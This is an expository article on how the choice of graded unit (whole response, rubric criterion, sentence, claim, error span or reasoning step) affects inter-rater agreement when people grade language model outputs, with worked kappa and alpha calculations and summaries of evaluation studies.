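# Inter-rater agreement on the unit being graded in model responses, reasoning traces and agent runs

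## What it means for raters to agree on a unit

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who independently judge the same material reach the same judgements. Human grading of language model output depends on it. The output may be a response to a question, a reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) or an agent run (the full record of a model's messages, tool calls and results on one task). Before grading starts, someone has to decide what counts as a single graded item, or unit. The unit can be the whole response, a sentence, a claim, a marked passage, a step of reasoning or an action, and the choice changes the score even when no rater makes a mistake.

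Take a short invented response about Canberra:

> Canberra is the capital of Australia. It lies inland, it has more people than Sydney, and it is the seat of the federal parliament. The High Court sits there too.

The three sentences hold one, three and one claims. Sydney is far larger than Canberra, so one claim in the second sentence is false. A rater who grades by claim gives the response 4/5, one who grades by sentence gives it 2/3, and one who passes or fails the response as a whole fails it. These grades differ even though the raters agree on the facts. The scores also change differently when the text changes. If the response had also put Canberra on the coast, the score by claim would drop to 3/5 and the score by sentence would stay at 2/3. If the writer had split the second sentence into three, the score by sentence would rise to 4/5 with no change in content.

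People use such labels to compare models. If two models make false claims at the same rate, the one that packs more claims into each sentence will look worse when raters grade by sentence. People also use the labels to train reward models, which learn to predict human ratings and whose predictions then guide the training of another model. A "fail" on the whole Canberra response doesn't show which of its five claims caused it. A third use is to check automatic graders, which are language models that label text in place of people. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) does this by adding the model to the pool of human raters and computing agreement across the mixed group. That comparison is easy to interpret only if the model and the people label the same units.

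### Dividing, selecting and labelling

Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, divides the coder's work in content analysis (the systematic coding of texts for research) into three operations. The coder first partitions the material into segments that do not overlap, then identifies which segments bear on the research question, and finally gives each of those a category or a value. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe unitizing as only the first two operations. That narrower sense is handier because it separates finding units from grading them.

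Raters can part ways at any of the three:

- **Dividing.** One rater cuts the second Canberra sentence at its commas and gets three units. Another leaves it whole.
- **Selecting.** Suppose the response had opened with "Happy to help, it's a lovely city." One rater skips this as chatter and the other keeps it as a claim, so one divides by five and the other by six.
- **Labelling.** Both raters hold the same unit, the claim about Sydney, and both know it is false. One records a minor error and the other a major one.

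Disagreement in an early operation carries into later ones, since two raters who divide a text differently may not have the same units to label. *Nomothetic and idiographic determinants of dietary lapses and adherence*, a study of short written answers about dieting, reports agreement separately for dividing answers into units and for categorizing those units. Two trained student assistants first decided how many units each of 5,190 answers contained. They differed on 391 answers, and their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first author then settled every conflict, which left 5,697 units, and the same assistants sorted these into categories with an agreement of 0.88. The second figure is respectable, but it applies only to labelling units that a third person had fixed. Two coders who worked separately from the raw answers onward would not have had the same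 list of units, so 0.88 doesn't show how closely their final results would have matched.

Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier (2015), in *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma (γ) for Inter-Annotator Agreement Measure*, call the labelling of ready-made units "pure categorization". They list twelve kinds of annotation task from linguistics, most of which require annotators to find the units as well as label them. Grading the claims in a response also requires both steps, unless someone has already split the response into claims.

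### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the observed agreement, Po, which is the share of units to which two raters give the same label. But raters who guess also agree some of the time, and how often they do depends on how often each label is used. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which 95% of the items belong to one category. Two raters who label at random in those proportions will agree on 90.5% of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. This problem is common in tasks where people mark passages, because most of the text stays unmarked. *RedactionBench* (2026), which concerns the removal of sensitive text from documents, notes that a labeller could get a high agreement rate on that task by calling everything safe.

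The remedy is to estimate the agreement that chance alone would produce, the expected agreement Pe, and to ask how much of the remaining room the raters filled. Cohen's kappa does this directly:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Krippendorff's alpha has the same structure but starts from disagreement, with Do for the observed and De for the expected amount:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Both equal 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance, and both can go negative. Correcting for chance can lower a score sharply. When Mathet and colleagues hold observed agreement at 0.9, the corrected value is 0.8 if expected agreement is 0.5, 0.67 if it is 0.7, and zero if it is 0.9. In the dieting study, coders agreed on the number of units in about 92% of answers, but the corrected value was only 0.47, presumably because most answers contained a single unit, which made chance agreement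 high.

An example from Artstein and Poesio shows where the expected figure comes from. Two raters sort 100 utterances from a dialogue into statements and requests for information.

| | Rater A: statement | Rater A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rater B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 50 utterances, so Po is 0.70. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own label rates. A says "statement" 30% of the time and B 40%, so they would agree by chance on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 of the utterances. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.16 / 0.46, or 0.348.

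Alpha pools all 200 labels, 70 "statement" and 130 "request", regardless of which rater gave them. Its expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn from the pool differ, which is 2 × 70 × 130 / (200 × 199) = 0.457. Observed disagreement is 0.30, so alpha is 1 − 0.30 / 0.457 = 0.344. Scott's pi, an older coefficient, also pools the labels but omits the small correction for drawing without replacement, so it divides by 200 × 200 instead of 200 × 199 and gives 0.341.

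For two raters and plain categories, alpha is therefore pi with a small-sample correction, and the two converge as the number of items grows. Alpha is not equivalent to Cohen's kappa, as the table above shows. In *Counting on Consensus*, a recent survey of agreement measures for language data, James (2026) mistakenly calls the two "mathematically equivalent" in this situation. The error looks harmless when the values are as close as 0.344 and 0.348, but it matters more when one rater is stricter than the other.

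Suppose a lenient rater flags 10 claims out of 100 as false, and a strict one flags the same 10 and 40 more. They agree on 60 claims. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own rate of flagging, which gives 0.50 here and a kappa of 0.20. Alpha uses the pooled labels instead and comes out at 0.05. Artstein and Poesio recommend a pooled coefficient, pi or alpha, for testing whether other raters following the same instructions would produce the same data. They add that in practice the gap between the two kinds of coefficient is usually small and shrinks as the number of raters grows. They also warn that the coefficient many papers report as "kappa" for three or more raters is Fleiss's, which is a generalization of Scott's pi.

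Alpha is useful for grading projects because it accepts any number of raters, tolerates missing labels, and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. For example, it can treat "minor error" against "major error" as a smaller disagreement than "no error" against "major error". But *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) describes it as a measure for cases where people apply labels to the same objects or "predefined units". Both alpha and kappa need a shared list of items, and neither, in its ordinary form, can show that the raters drew up different lists.

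### Repeating each other and being right

These coefficients measure whether raters agree with one another (reliability), not whether the unit and its label capture what the grade is meant to measure (validity). Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition of validity, since raters who contradict each other cannot all be right, but they point out that two raters can share a prejudice and both be wrong. James adds that oversimplified instructions alone can raise agreement.

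It is easy to make units more reliable by making them less valid. A computer that splits a text at every space will find the same units each time, but few people would want to check the truth of a response word by word. *Day 3*, a set of teaching notes on classical content analysis, uses this kind of splitting as its example of perfectly reliable unitizing. It contrasts this with trained people dividing text into "quasi-sentences", which it calls perfectly valid, with a question mark.

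Krippendorff points out that units can be easy to agree on and still be unsuitable for coding. Researchers can separate and count book pages, camera shots or 30-second stretches of radio without dispute, which gives an impression of objectivity. But a 30-second cut through a talk show may separate a question from its answer and leave the coder with a fragment that nobody can interpret. Sentences in a model's response have a milder version of this problem. Raters can identify them easily, but the second Canberra sentence still combines two true claims with a false one. Krippendorff also criticizes the opposite practice, common in qualitative research, of letting units emerge as the reader highlights what seems relevant. He thinks the conclusions are poorly supported unless somebody tests whether other readers would highlight the same passages.

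When raters grade whole responses, they can hardly disagree about where the unit starts and stops, so the difficulty is in choosing a label. According to *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification*, coders usually find sentences, paragraphs and entire documents hard to place in a single category, and this lowers their agreement. Smaller units create a different problem, because a claim can lose its meaning out of context. A rater can't check "It has more people than Sydney" without knowing what "it" is. Content analysts call the surrounding text a coder may consult the "context unit". It need not be the same size as the graded unit, and instructions to raters should specify both.

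For labels that will train a model, a high agreement coefficient is not a good predictor of success. Artstein and Poesio report simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which learning algorithms coped with very noisy labels as long as the disagreements had no pattern, but had trouble with highly consistent labels when the few remaining disagreements had one. Disagreement about units can have a pattern that a reward model could learn, as when one rater always leaves long sentences whole and another always splits them. Artstein and Poesio still want an acceptable level of agreement as a minimum, because a pattern that generalizes well may not reflect anything of interest.

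### Guetzkow's coefficient and the neglect that followed

Krippendorff credits Guetzkow (1950) with the first attempt to measure the reliability of unitizing. Guetzkow's coefficient compared only the number of units that two observers found. Two raters who each mark three errors in a long response agree perfectly by that standard, even if they have marked six different passages. The first step of the dieting study has the same limitation. Its 0.47 measures agreement on the number of units per answer, so two coders who both found two units in an answer counted as agreeing even if they had divided it at different points.

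Osgood in 1959 and Holsti in 1969 used a percentage-like index of whether two observers had selected the same kinds of predefined units. Krippendorff objects that the index cannot measure partial overlap between units and does not correct for chance agreement.

For decades after that, most researchers did not measure agreement on units. Mathet and colleagues quote Krippendorff as saying that the field had "largely ignored" the reliability of unitizing "in favor of coding predefined units". He attributes this mainly to a lack of suitable measures, and he criticizes his own work too. His 1995 coefficient was so complicated that it discouraged potential users, and he withdrew a later simplification after a French research group found it insensitive in a way it should not have been. Coefficients designed for unitizing now exist, with free software to compute them.

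That explanation probably covers only part of the neglect. Artstein and Poesio describe a different cause: people in computational linguistics assume that words, utterances and noun phrases are natural objects that anyone would pick out, so they see nothing to check. Others deliberately set the question aside. Van Enschot's *Taming our wild data* discusses only predefined units, though it allows that finding units and labelling them may depend on each other.

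Some studies still report agreement on categories but not on units. *Mapping the Distribution and Depth of Metacognitive Processes in Generative AI-Assisted Learning*, a study of how learners work with AI systems, reports kappas between 0.85 and 0.90 for its categories but no separate figure for its units. In the interaction logs, a unit could be either a whole exchange of prompt and response or a "separable clause" serving one metacognitive function (roughly, one act of managing one's own thinking), and two careful raters could easily disagree about which clauses are separable. The study acknowledges this gap and claims consistency only for the assignment of categories. Software for measuring agreement on units had been available for years by then, so a lack of measures can't explain the omission.

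## Choosing the unit in a written response

People commonly grade written responses by one of five units.

| Unit | What the rater does | What it can catch | Where raters diverge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | Gives one score or verdict | Overall usefulness, including gaps | How much each fault should weigh |
| Rubric criterion | Decides whether the response meets a prepared requirement | Anything the rubric's writer thought of, including gaps | Requirements that the response half meets |
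| Sentence | Labels each sentence | The rough location of a fault | Sentences that are partly right |
| Claim | Checks one statement at a time | Which statement is false | How far to split, and which context to keep |
| Error span | Marks the faulty words and rates their severity | The exact location of a fault | Which words to mark, and whether they hold one fault or two |

### Whole responses and rubric criteria

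Raters who give one score to a whole response have to decide for themselves how much each fault matters. Two raters can notice the same false sentence in a long answer and score the answer differently, because one thinks the mistake ruins the answer and the other thinks it is trivial. Asking only whether the response contains an error avoids the scale but loses information. Castilho (2021), in *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project*, had professional translators look for errors in machine-translated documents. On one set, they agreed that every document contained an error. Kappa is undefined in this case because observed and expected agreement are both 100%.

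With a rubric, somebody divides the grading standard for each question into a list of criteria, and raters read the full response and decide whether it meets each one. All raters use the same list, so they can't disagree about how many units there are. Dividing is still difficult, but the rubric's writer does it instead of the raters. For example, "Says that Canberra is the capital and the seat of parliament" combines two requirements, so raters have to guess whether a response that meets only the first one passes. The writer can fix this for all raters before grading starts.

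Raters also agree better on some criteria than on others. In a second study of translation grading, *Towards Document-Level Human MT Evaluation* (Castilho, 2021), four translators graded the same sentences for adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and fluency. Alpha was 0.51 for adequacy and 0.27 for fluency. A single agreement figure for a whole rubric would hide a gap like that. A rubric also covers only what its writer anticipated. A catch-all criterion such as "contains no false statements" can cover the gaps, but raters are then in effect judging the whole response again.

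### From sentences to claims

Sentences that mix true and false claims, like the second one about Canberra, are common. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had people check biographies written by three language models against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. A rater who grades by sentence needs either a "partly supported" label, which Min and colleagues think is subjective enough to lower agreement, or a strict rule that fails the sentence for one bad detail. The unit can also change the size of a finding. PerplexityAI, the only one of the three with a search engine, was less accurate about obscure people than famous ones. The relative drop was 50% when the researchers counted facts and 64% when they counted sentences.

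Min and colleagues preferred the "atomic fact", a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. A response's score is the share of its atomic facts that a chosen source supports, and a model's score is the average over the responses in which it answered. A biography in which 21 of 30 atomic facts are supported scores 70%.

Turning a sentence into a list of facts takes several decisions. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, an extraction method that uses a language model to make these decisions in a fixed order.

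The model first reads each sentence with the question and the neighbouring text, discards the sentence if it has no verifiable content, and otherwise trims it to the verifiable part. People find even this step hard. When Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators decide which sentences contained a factual claim, alpha was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final round, after the annotators had discussed their disagreements.

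Next the model checks for sentences that readers could take in two ways. In one example sentence, John emphasized the support he received from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". John may have talked about mentorship, or the writer may have added that interpretation. A sentence passes if a group of readers, given the context, would probably agree on one reading. Otherwise, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

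The model then splits the sentence and restores missing context. In an answer about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets show the fact-checker which words the model inferred.

Two careful people can go through the same steps and get different claims. Take this invented sentence:

> According to the manufacturer, the battery lasts ten hours and charges in one if it is kept above freezing.

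Suppose the manufacturer's data sheet makes both statements, but independent tests found that the battery lasts seven hours and that charging takes one hour above freezing and three hours below it. Rater A reads the sentence as a report of what the manufacturer says. Rater B thinks the figures themselves need checking because readers will believe them.

| Rater A keeps the attribution | Rater B removes it |
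|---|---|
| The manufacturer says the battery lasts ten hours: true | The battery lasts ten hours: false |
| The manufacturer says the battery charges in one hour above freezing: true | The battery charges in one hour above freezing: true |
| Score: 2/2 | Score: 1/2 |

The raters know the same facts and found the same number of claims. A third rater might count "The manufacturer has published figures for this battery" as a separate claim and give 2/3. A less careful rater might drop the condition, mark "The battery charges in one hour" as false because of cold weather, and give 0/2. If the rest of the response contains eight true claims, A's total is 10/10 and B's is 9/10, so the disagreement is much easier to see in the labels than in the score.

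### Claims that are too small or too full

Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York. It divides neatly into one claim for each state, but further splitting can produce the claim "California exists". Trivial claims like this are nearly always true, so they raise the score.

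Extraction methods differ a lot in how finely they split a text into claims. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites a comparison in which one method found 20.2 claims per biography and another found 32.9. With those counts, a biography with five false claims that neither method splits, and whose other claims are all true, would score about 75% by the first method and 85% by the second.

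Small claims also lose their context. One of Gunjal and Durrett's examples is a biography of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, that credits her with an athletics medal from 1986. If the claim only replaces "she" with "Ann Jansson", evidence about another person of that name could seem to confirm it, so the claim has to identify her as "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer". But if it also gives her date of birth and her club, the checker needs a document that confirms all of this, and a mistake in the birth date would make the claim about the medal look false. Gunjal and Durrett call a claim "molecular" if it can stand alone with as little added information as possible.

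Gunjal and Durrett tested how often added context hides the location of an error. They took claims from ChatGPT responses, had a language model add context to each, and picked out the claims that now contained a second fact. They then generated an article that supported the original claim but not the added fact, and ran an automatic checker. With a loosely worded instruction to add context, 13.4% of all claims flipped from supported to unsupported, compared with 3.9% under a stricter instruction. They read the flipped claims and judged that 72.5% of those from the loose instruction and 43.8% of those from the stricter one contained more than they needed, or roughly 10% and 2% of all claims.

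Metropolitansky and Larson doubt that people can judge consistently whether a claim has "enough" context, so they propose testing whether the missing context changes the verdict. A checker verifies the claim as written and again with all the available context added, and the missing context is a problem only if the two verdicts differ. For example, "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if Smith was talking about electric vehicles and opposes regulation of AI, a checker could wrongly call the claim false. Leaving "the court" that halted the Florida recount unnamed is unlikely to change the verdict, because only one court fits the description.

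Some recent checks suggest that language models seldom make serious errors when extracting claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the response and 13 that made no sense without context. For *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, researchers examined 120 passages and found problems in 11 of the decompositions, most commonly a slight shift in meaning. Correcting and rescoring those 11 changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged across all 120 passages.

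These checks measure whether a person finds the machine's division acceptable, which is a weaker test than whether the person would have divided the text the same way. When experts in the FActScore project could freely revise the facts an older model had drafted, they split facts in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. Raters A and B would probably find each other's lists of battery claims reasonable, but they would still report different scores.

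Splitting a compound claim into parts can also help or hurt an automatic checker. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), a checker that judges the whole claim in one pass can miss a false part because the evidence for the true parts outweighs it. Splitting helped most on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, but the paper also finds signs that excessive splitting adds noise. The result depends on how the verdicts on the parts are combined. *CREDENCE* describes its rule in two incompatible ways, as a majority vote and as a rule that a single refuted part refutes the whole claim. A claim with two true parts and one false part passes under the majority vote but fails under the other rule.

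*The Warrant Gap* (2026) examines a different cause of bad splits. A method that has to fill six fixed slots for every claim (who, what, when, where, why and how) breaks short claims into fragments that nobody can interpret. The paper compares this with splitting a claim into only as many facts as it contains. In one version, the checker verifies each fact again with the full claim in view, so the full claim serves as the context unit. Human raters can work the same way.

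### Marking errors where they occur

The best-known schemes for marking errors within a text come from machine translation. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a rater highlights each faulty stretch of a translation, picks an error type such as mistranslation or grammar from a fixed list, and rates the error's severity. The score is a weighted total of the errors, commonly with one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

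Under that weighting, the way raters group errors can double the penalty. Suppose a translation turns "the old town hall" into "the new city church". Two raters notice the same faults, but one marks the phrase as a single major error and deducts five points, while the other marks "new" and "church" as separate major errors and deducts ten.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a simpler scheme. Raters mark error spans, label each one minor or major without choosing an error type, and then score the whole translation. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) reports that ESA was 32% faster than MQM in its trials, and that raters agreed better both with one another and with their own earlier work. A score computed from the marked spans alone did less well than the rater's final score, perhaps because the final score lets raters adjust for things that no single span captures. The two schemes differ in their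 labels and in how they reach a score, so the higher agreement doesn't show that ESA raters agreed better on where the errors were.

Professional translators used ESA at WMT 2024, part of a yearly machine translation competition. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), which compares human and automatic marking on that data, mentions that spans can't overlap but can start or end inside a word. A rater who finds a wrong word inside a clumsy phrase therefore can't mark both separately, and a rater who marks only a wrong ending will differ from one who marks the full word.

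Marking hallucinations (statements in a response that the evidence doesn't support) raises the same difficulty. In "it has more people than Sydney", one rater might highlight "more", another "Sydney" and a third the whole clause. None of them is wrong, since changing either "more" to "fewer" or "Sydney" to "Hobart" would fix the error. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats span marking as unitizing for this reason. Raters may agree completely on which responses contain a hallucination but agree much less on which words to highlight.

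### What happened when researchers varied the unit

The main experimental evidence for small units comes from *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023). Raters judged whether 120 long summaries of science fiction stories or biomedical articles were faithful to their sources. In one condition, three raters scored each summary as a whole, on a 100-point scale for the stories and a 5-point scale for the articles. In the other, a different group of three marked each clause as supported or not, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. The researchers had already split the sentences into clauses at conjunctions and punctuation, so raters didn't have to do this themselves.

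They measured disagreement as the standard deviation between raters' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

| | Whole summary | By clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with the models partly blocked from copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Both methods ranked the summarization systems in the same order, but the clause scores had narrower confidence intervals, so Krishna and colleagues recommend small units for long summaries.

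The advantage is real for anyone who needs a stable score per summary, but at least part of it comes from averaging. If raters each misjudge one clause in ten at random, their mistakes give a standard deviation of 30 points on a single clause. For the average over a 20-clause summary, the standard deviation is only 6.7 points because most of the mistakes cancel out, even though the raters are no better at judging each clause.

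Agreement on clauses was good for the stories (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74) but only moderate for the articles (0.53), and there is no matching kappa for whole summaries. The comparison also changed more than the unit, because different people rated the clauses and the whole summaries, the clause raters saw highlighted passages in the source, and a single step on a 5-point scale equals at least 20 points out of 100.

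Another result from the same study fits the averaging explanation. When each rater's score used only a random half of the clauses, the standard deviation rose by 30–40%. With 30% of the clauses or fewer, the biomedical scores varied more between raters than whole-summary scores did. Some of this extra variation came from each rater having a different sample of clauses.

Castilho's second study separates the size of the unit from how much text raters can see. Eight translators graded machine translations of 14 short documents (513 sentences) from English into Brazilian Portuguese. They graded some sentences alone and in random order, and others with the full document in view. After reading a document, they also gave it one overall score. For each of two test sets, one group of four graded the isolated sentences, and the other group graded the sentences in context and the documents. The figures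 below are alphas.

| | Isolated sentence | Sentence in context | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, set 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Adequacy, set 2 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Fluency, set 1 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Fluency, set 2 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| Preferred translation, set 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | −0.13 |
| Preferred translation, set 2 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.19 |

Whole documents had the lowest agreement in every row, though those coefficients come from only 14 documents. Neither kind of sentence grading had consistently higher agreement than the other, and small differences between them could easily come from the different groups of translators.

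Grading sentences in isolation still has risks. Castilho found repeated cases in which translators misjudged a sentence because they couldn't see the rest of the text. Portuguese marks gender where English often doesn't, so a sentence that gives a female politician a masculine form can look flawless by itself. Four translators can all give it full marks and agree perfectly on a wrong score. In earlier work that Castilho cites, about a third of 300 sentences needed context beyond the sentence itself for translation or grading. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, also ask whether a translation should get a perfect score when the rater can tell only that it might be correct. Two raters who answer that differently will disagree about every sentence of this kind.

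The translators preferred to grade sentences with the document in view, and found errors easier to spot and the work less tiring that way. In Castilho's earlier project, however, translators rated scoring whole documents as far more tiring than scoring single sentences. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) compared data from two years of the WMT competition and found that raters agreed better on document scores, but took considerably longer, when they could see the full document on screen at once.

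### Double counting, omissions and cost

Grading in small units can penalise a response twice for one mistake. In an example from Min and colleagues, a model lists three television programmes in which the singer Ylona Garcia has appeared. The sentence yields eight facts, four of which are supported. Two are false because Wikipedia doesn't support her appearance in two of the programmes. The last two say that those programmes are TV shows, which is true but doesn't matter if she wasn't in them, so raters labelled them "irrelevant".

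The instructions describe irrelevant facts as material that should be removed from the biography, which would give Garcia's sentence 4/6. But the published scores work out only if irrelevant facts stay in the denominator and so count against the model, which gives 4/8. ChatGPT's 58.3%, for instance, is the 50.0% of supported facts divided by everything except the refusals. Without the irrelevant facts it would be about 65%, and PerplexityAI's score would rise from 71.5% to about 85%. Many of PerplexityAI's irrelevant facts had nothing to do with an earlier mistake, since it often copied unrelated search results into its answers. A rule meant to prevent double counting would have to treat these differently from irrelevant facts that follow from an earlier mistake.

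The raters in that project agreed on 96%, 90% and 88% of labels for the three systems. Corrected for chance, agreement was roughly 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73, assuming the doubly rated tenth of the data had the same mix of labels as the rest. As in the dieting study, other people had already chosen the units, so these figures measure agreement only on the labels. About a fifth of the label disagreements were plain mistakes, and most came from facts that were open to interpretation, such as whether an actor who produced one music video "was a producer".

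Small units also miss whatever a response leaves out. Suppose an answer about a painkiller gives the right dose but doesn't warn people with stomach ulcers. Every sentence and claim in it is correct, and raters have no faulty words to highlight, so they can agree on every unit and still pass a dangerous answer. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures precision and not recall, so a model can raise it by writing less. Translation raters can point to the passage in the original that the translator skipped, but an answer to an open question has no original to compare with. A rubric criterion such as "warns people with stomach ulcers" can catch the omission if somebody thought to write it, and a whole-response score can reflect it if the rater notices.

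Equal weighting causes a similar problem, because a wrong dose lowers an answer's score only as much as a wrong publication date. Krishna and colleagues counted each clause the same. They note that some clauses matter more than others, but doubt that one notion of importance would suit every subject and reader.

Grading small units also takes money and time. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography, each with 26 to 41 facts. In the *LongEval* trials, raters who worked without highlighted passages took a median of 41 seconds per clause, but almost two minutes per clause for the first five, while they were getting to know the source. They would lose that gain in speed if their clauses came from many different documents. Grading a random half of the clauses costs less, and the resulting scores still correlated with the full ones at 0.78–0.89 (Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely two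 rankings match). It works poorly when serious errors are rare, because if a summary has only one bad clause, graders will miss it half the time.

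## Deciding where a reasoning step begins and ends

Reasoning traces are harder to divide than finished answers. They contain abandoned calculations, repeated results and second thoughts, sometimes within one sentence, and they can be very long. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 456 steps per trace for the reasoning model QwQ-32B on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. That count depends on the paper's definition of a step, and many researchers use a coarser one.

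According to *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the vast majority of published work starts a new step at every blank line. Other projects start one at every sentence, or at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" that signal a change of direction. Some have one person divide the traces by hand, and others use a language model.

The rules give very different results even on a short text. Here is an invented trace for the question of what twelve notebooks cost at 7 dollars each, with 20% off orders of more than ten and 4 dollars for delivery:

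```
Twelve notebooks at 7 dollars cost 74 dollars. The order is over ten, so 20% comes off.
20% of 74 is 14.80.
74 - 14.80 = 59.20.
```

Delivery adds 4 dollars, so the total is 63.20, but I should check the first step.

Wait, 12 x 7 is 84. 20% of 84 is 16.80, which leaves 67.20. With delivery the total is 71.20.
```

| Rule | Steps |
|---|---|
| New step at "but", "wait" or "alternatively" | 3, or 2 if only capitalised words count |
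| New step after a blank line | 3 |
| New step on every line | 5 |
| New step at every sentence | 8 |
| Sentences, split where the clauses do different jobs | 9 |

Splitting at the markers and splitting at blank lines both produce three steps, but with different boundaries. Splitting at blank lines makes each paragraph a step. Splitting at the markers puts everything up to "63.20" in one step, "but I should check the first step" in another, and the last paragraph in a third. A coefficient that compares only the number of units, like Guetzkow's, would show perfect agreement here.

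The trace starts with a wrong answer to 12 × 7 and ends with the correction. A rater who fails only the step with the miscalculation fails one of three steps if each paragraph counts as a step, and one of eight if each sentence does.

### When the prompt and the segmenter disagree

A computer can easily split a reasoning trace at blank lines, but blank lines are a matter of layout. Wang and colleagues point out that they can fall in the middle of a piece of code, a derivation or a list of cases. Some models also use few blank lines, so this rule groups a lot of reasoning into a single step.

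*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) is a preregistered attempt to reproduce Zhao's finding that a trace is more likely to end in the right answer if the model's uncertainty about that answer never rises from one step to the next. This can't be checked on a trace with only one step, so Cochran excluded every problem that yielded fewer than two usable steps. The rule removed between 0.0% and 14.0% of the problems across four models and two sets of mathematics problems.

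The worst case was Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where Cochran lost 185 of 1,319 problems (14%). The loss on the same set was 1.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and zero for a small DeepSeek model.

The cause was that the prompt told the models to put each reasoning step "on its own line", but the segmenter (the program that divides the text) looked for a blank line between steps. When a model followed the instruction literally and used single line breaks, the segmenter treated its reasoning as one long step. Cochran traced 100 of Mistral's GSM8K problems to confirm this. Of the 14 that the rule excluded, 13 had fewer than two steps when split at blank lines, and all 14 had at least two when split at single line breaks.

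Besides causing exclusions, dividing at blank lines made the steps coarser. Dividing at single line breaks instead would have raised the median number of steps from 2 to 8 for Mistral and from 7 to 25 for Qwen. Qwen lost few problems to exclusion, but its steps were still far coarser than the prompt had asked for.

This also makes the models hard to compare. Uncertainty has few chances to rise in a trace with two or three steps, and 69.3% of Mistral's usable GSM8K traces passed the test, against 56.3% of Qwen's. Cochran attributes part of that gap to the number of steps. To limit costs, Cochran also allowed at most eight steps per trace and put all the remaining text in the last one. Roughly half of Qwen's traces on the harder MATH-500 set had at least eight steps, so their final "step" could be of any length.

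Cochran calls the mismatch a defect in the protocol. The plan included a comparison with the line-break rule, but Cochran had not run it by publication. Zhao's original study looked first for written labels such as "Step 1:" and reported no exclusions. Cochran had avoided relying on labels because that works only if the model writes them. Printing the step counts for a few traces from each model would probably have revealed the mismatch before the main run.

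Wang and colleagues use a modified rule that starts a new step at a blank line only if the text before it ends in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. This keeps many derivations and pieces of code together, because their lines seldom end in such punctuation. It can also join text that should be separate steps. If the third line of the notebook trace ended in "59.20" with no full stop, the first two paragraphs would become one step.

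### Sentences and signal words

Sentences don't depend on layout, but mathematical text can make their boundaries hard to detect. A formula on its own line may have no full stop, and a program that splits at every full stop will cut "14.80" at the decimal point.

The bigger difficulty is that one sentence can have two functions. Lee and colleagues give the example "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check." The first half is a result and the second half is a plan to check it, so a rater limited to one label must ignore half the sentence. Their rule treats each sentence as one step but splits it when its clauses have different functions. Under this rule, the fifth sentence of the notebook trace becomes two steps.

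This rule produces better units, but it also makes the division depend on the labels. Raters have to agree on a clause's function before they can agree on whether to cut there. Raters who only grade whether each step is correct would have no reason to separate "x should be 17" from the plan to check it.

Signal words are a rough guide to changes of direction, since "but" can introduce a new approach or just join two halves of a thought. The rule also leaves everything between two signal words in one step, however much happens there. In the notebook trace, the miscalculation, the discount and the first total all fall into the same step.

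### Dividing by hand or with a model

A person can avoid most of these mistakes by reading for meaning. Usually one person divides the traces and the others label the resulting steps, so everyone has the same units but the division is untested. Dividing traces by hand is also slow. Lee and colleagues divided 31 traces by hand and then used a language model for another 1,260, which came to almost 248,000 steps. They gave the model definitions and examples of where to cut and where not to.

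Wang and colleagues considered using a model to divide traces into steps but decided against it. They expect the division to change each time the model runs, because models are generally unstable on long texts. They also worry that a model asked to copy out a trace with step markers will alter the wording, so that raters judge a text the original model never wrote.

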